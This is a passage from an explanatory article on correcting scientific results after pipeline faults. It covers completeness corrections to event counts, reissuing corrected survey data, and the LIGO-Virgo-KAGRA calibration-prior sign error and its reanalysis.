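where K is the number kept, P the purity and ε the completeness. Suppose that nearly all of the 10,000 events in the example are real, so P is close to 1. The team had assumed a completeness of 0.90, which gives about 11,100 events. Tests now show that it was 0.60 ± 0.05, which gives about 16,700. The uncertainty in the completeness is 0.05/0.60, or 8%, so the total is uncertain by about 1,400 from this alone. Chance variation in the number of events adds only 1%.

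About 96 test events would give an uncertainty of 0.05. Reducing the 8% to 2% would take about 1,700 test events, which is practical with injections but rarely with real events.

The corrected count depends on when the fault began as well as on the completeness. If the fault began halfway through the period, the pipeline kept 6,000 events at 0.90 completeness and 4,000 at 0.60. The true number is 6,000/0.90 + 4,000/0.60, or about 13,300, so the figure of 16,700 is 25% too high.

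Assuming that the fault lasted for all 28 days, some conclusions survive and others do not:

| Conclusion from the 28 days | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| A particular event is real | Yes, if purity did not change |
| There were at least about 10,000 events | Yes, if purity did not change |
| There were about 11,100 events | No, there were about 16,700 ± 1,400 |
| Events became rarer after day 12 | No, the fault alone would reduce the number kept by a third |
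| This kind is twice as common as another | Only if completeness fell by the same factor for both |
| Bright events outnumber faint ones | Only if completeness is the same for both |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If the pipeline kept 80% of bright events and 40% of faint ones, it could have kept 6,667 bright and 3,333 faint events from a population with equal numbers of each.

Corrections can also change which theories fit the data. A theory that predicted 15,000 events would have looked wrong before the correction but is now only 1.2 standard deviations from the measured number.

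### When completeness fell to zero

Suppose the same fault made the pipeline reject every event of a second kind. K and ε are then both zero, and the formula gives 0/0. As with objects that a survey never selects for spectra, the kept data cannot provide an estimate of the true number, or even an upper limit. Testing cannot prove that completeness was exactly zero. If the pipeline recovers none of 50 injections, its completeness could be anywhere from zero to 6%, and because it could be zero, the true number of events still has no upper bound.

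If the raw data exist, the team can reprocess them with a working model and recover the events. If a trigger discarded them, a random reference sample may contain a few of the events. Otherwise, the team should treat the 28 days as time when the instrument was not observing this kind of event. For example, if the pipeline kept 60 of these events in the first 12 days at a completeness of 0.90, the rate is 60/(0.90 × 12), or about 5.6 a day. Dividing by all 40 days would underestimate the rate at about 1.7 a day.

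### Reissuing data and telling users

Acero-Cuellar and colleagues explain that each of Rubin's yearly releases will reprocess all the survey data collected so far, so a corrected model will be applied to even the oldest images. Rubin also saves storage by keeping small intermediate files from which it can regenerate some calibrated images, which makes accurate records of settings and software more important.

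Releases are about a year apart, so users need a notice well before the next one. It should give the affected dates, versions and kinds of event, along with the size and uncertainty of the correction. It should also go to people who received alerts directly, since they have their own copies.

Corrected data need a new name, and the old version should stay available so that people can check earlier papers against it. For example, the Virgo data in the latest public gravitational-wave release come from a later, offline reconstruction. Their channel name includes the label "Repro1A", so anyone who quotes the full name also identifies the version.

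### A sign error in gravitational-wave results

The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations have documented a fault that they did not notice for years, in statistical software that did not use machine learning. To estimate a source's mass and position, the software has to allow for errors in the detector's calibration. It does this with a prior, in this case a bell curve that should be centred on the measured calibration error. For signals from the first three observing runs, between September 2015 and March 2020, the software used the wrong prior for both LIGO detectors.

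When the calibration uncertainty is small, the mistake amounts to a reversed sign. A measured error of +2%, for example, would enter the analysis as −2%, leaving it off by 4%. The results still looked plausible. *GWTC-5.0* reports that the team noticed the inconsistency while analysing GW240925, the September 2024 signal that they used to measure the Hanford detector's calibration. The first run had begun nine years earlier.

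Abac and colleagues described the error in August 2025, in the methods paper for the previous catalogue. The error did not change the significance of any candidate, because the searches that find signals do not use this prior. The priors for Virgo were correct, and so were the results for new signals from the first part of the fourth observing run. In a preliminary reanalysis of the older signals, the typical change was no larger than the random variation between repeated runs of the analysis. The estimated position of the neutron-star merger GW170817 shifted only slightly, and its link to the light that telescopes saw still holds.

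Older results did not always need a complete new analysis. The software produces thousands of possible combinations of source properties and calibration errors, and a team can give each one a weight equal to the correct prior divided by the wrong one. This takes much less computation than starting again, but it fails if the old combinations hardly cover the values that the correct prior favours. *Mitigating Systematic Errors in Parameter Estimation of Binary Black Hole Mergers* (2026) supports the collaborations' account, except that it found a visible difference between the old and new calibration for GW191109. It found no significant difference for the other events it compared.

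The collaborations also traced the error into later work. Abac and colleagues list the state of each analysis in their tests of general relativity with the earlier catalogue's signals. Five had used the correct calibration for the older signals, and two do not use calibration uncertainty at all. The team reran three others and reweighted the old results for one more. Two still depend on results with the wrong prior, but only to choose which part of the data to analyse. Abac and colleagues also disclose a second small error in earlier catalogues, in a correction for how the software cuts out each stretch of data.

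An effect is harder to rule out in studies that combine many signals. If the error shifted each of 100 independent measurements by a tenth of its uncertainty, all in the same direction, the average would shift by an amount equal to its own uncertainty. The collaborations raised this concern in August 2025 and expected the effect to be negligible compared with other systematic errors. Nine months later, *GWTC-5.0* repeats that expectation and reports that the investigation was still under way.
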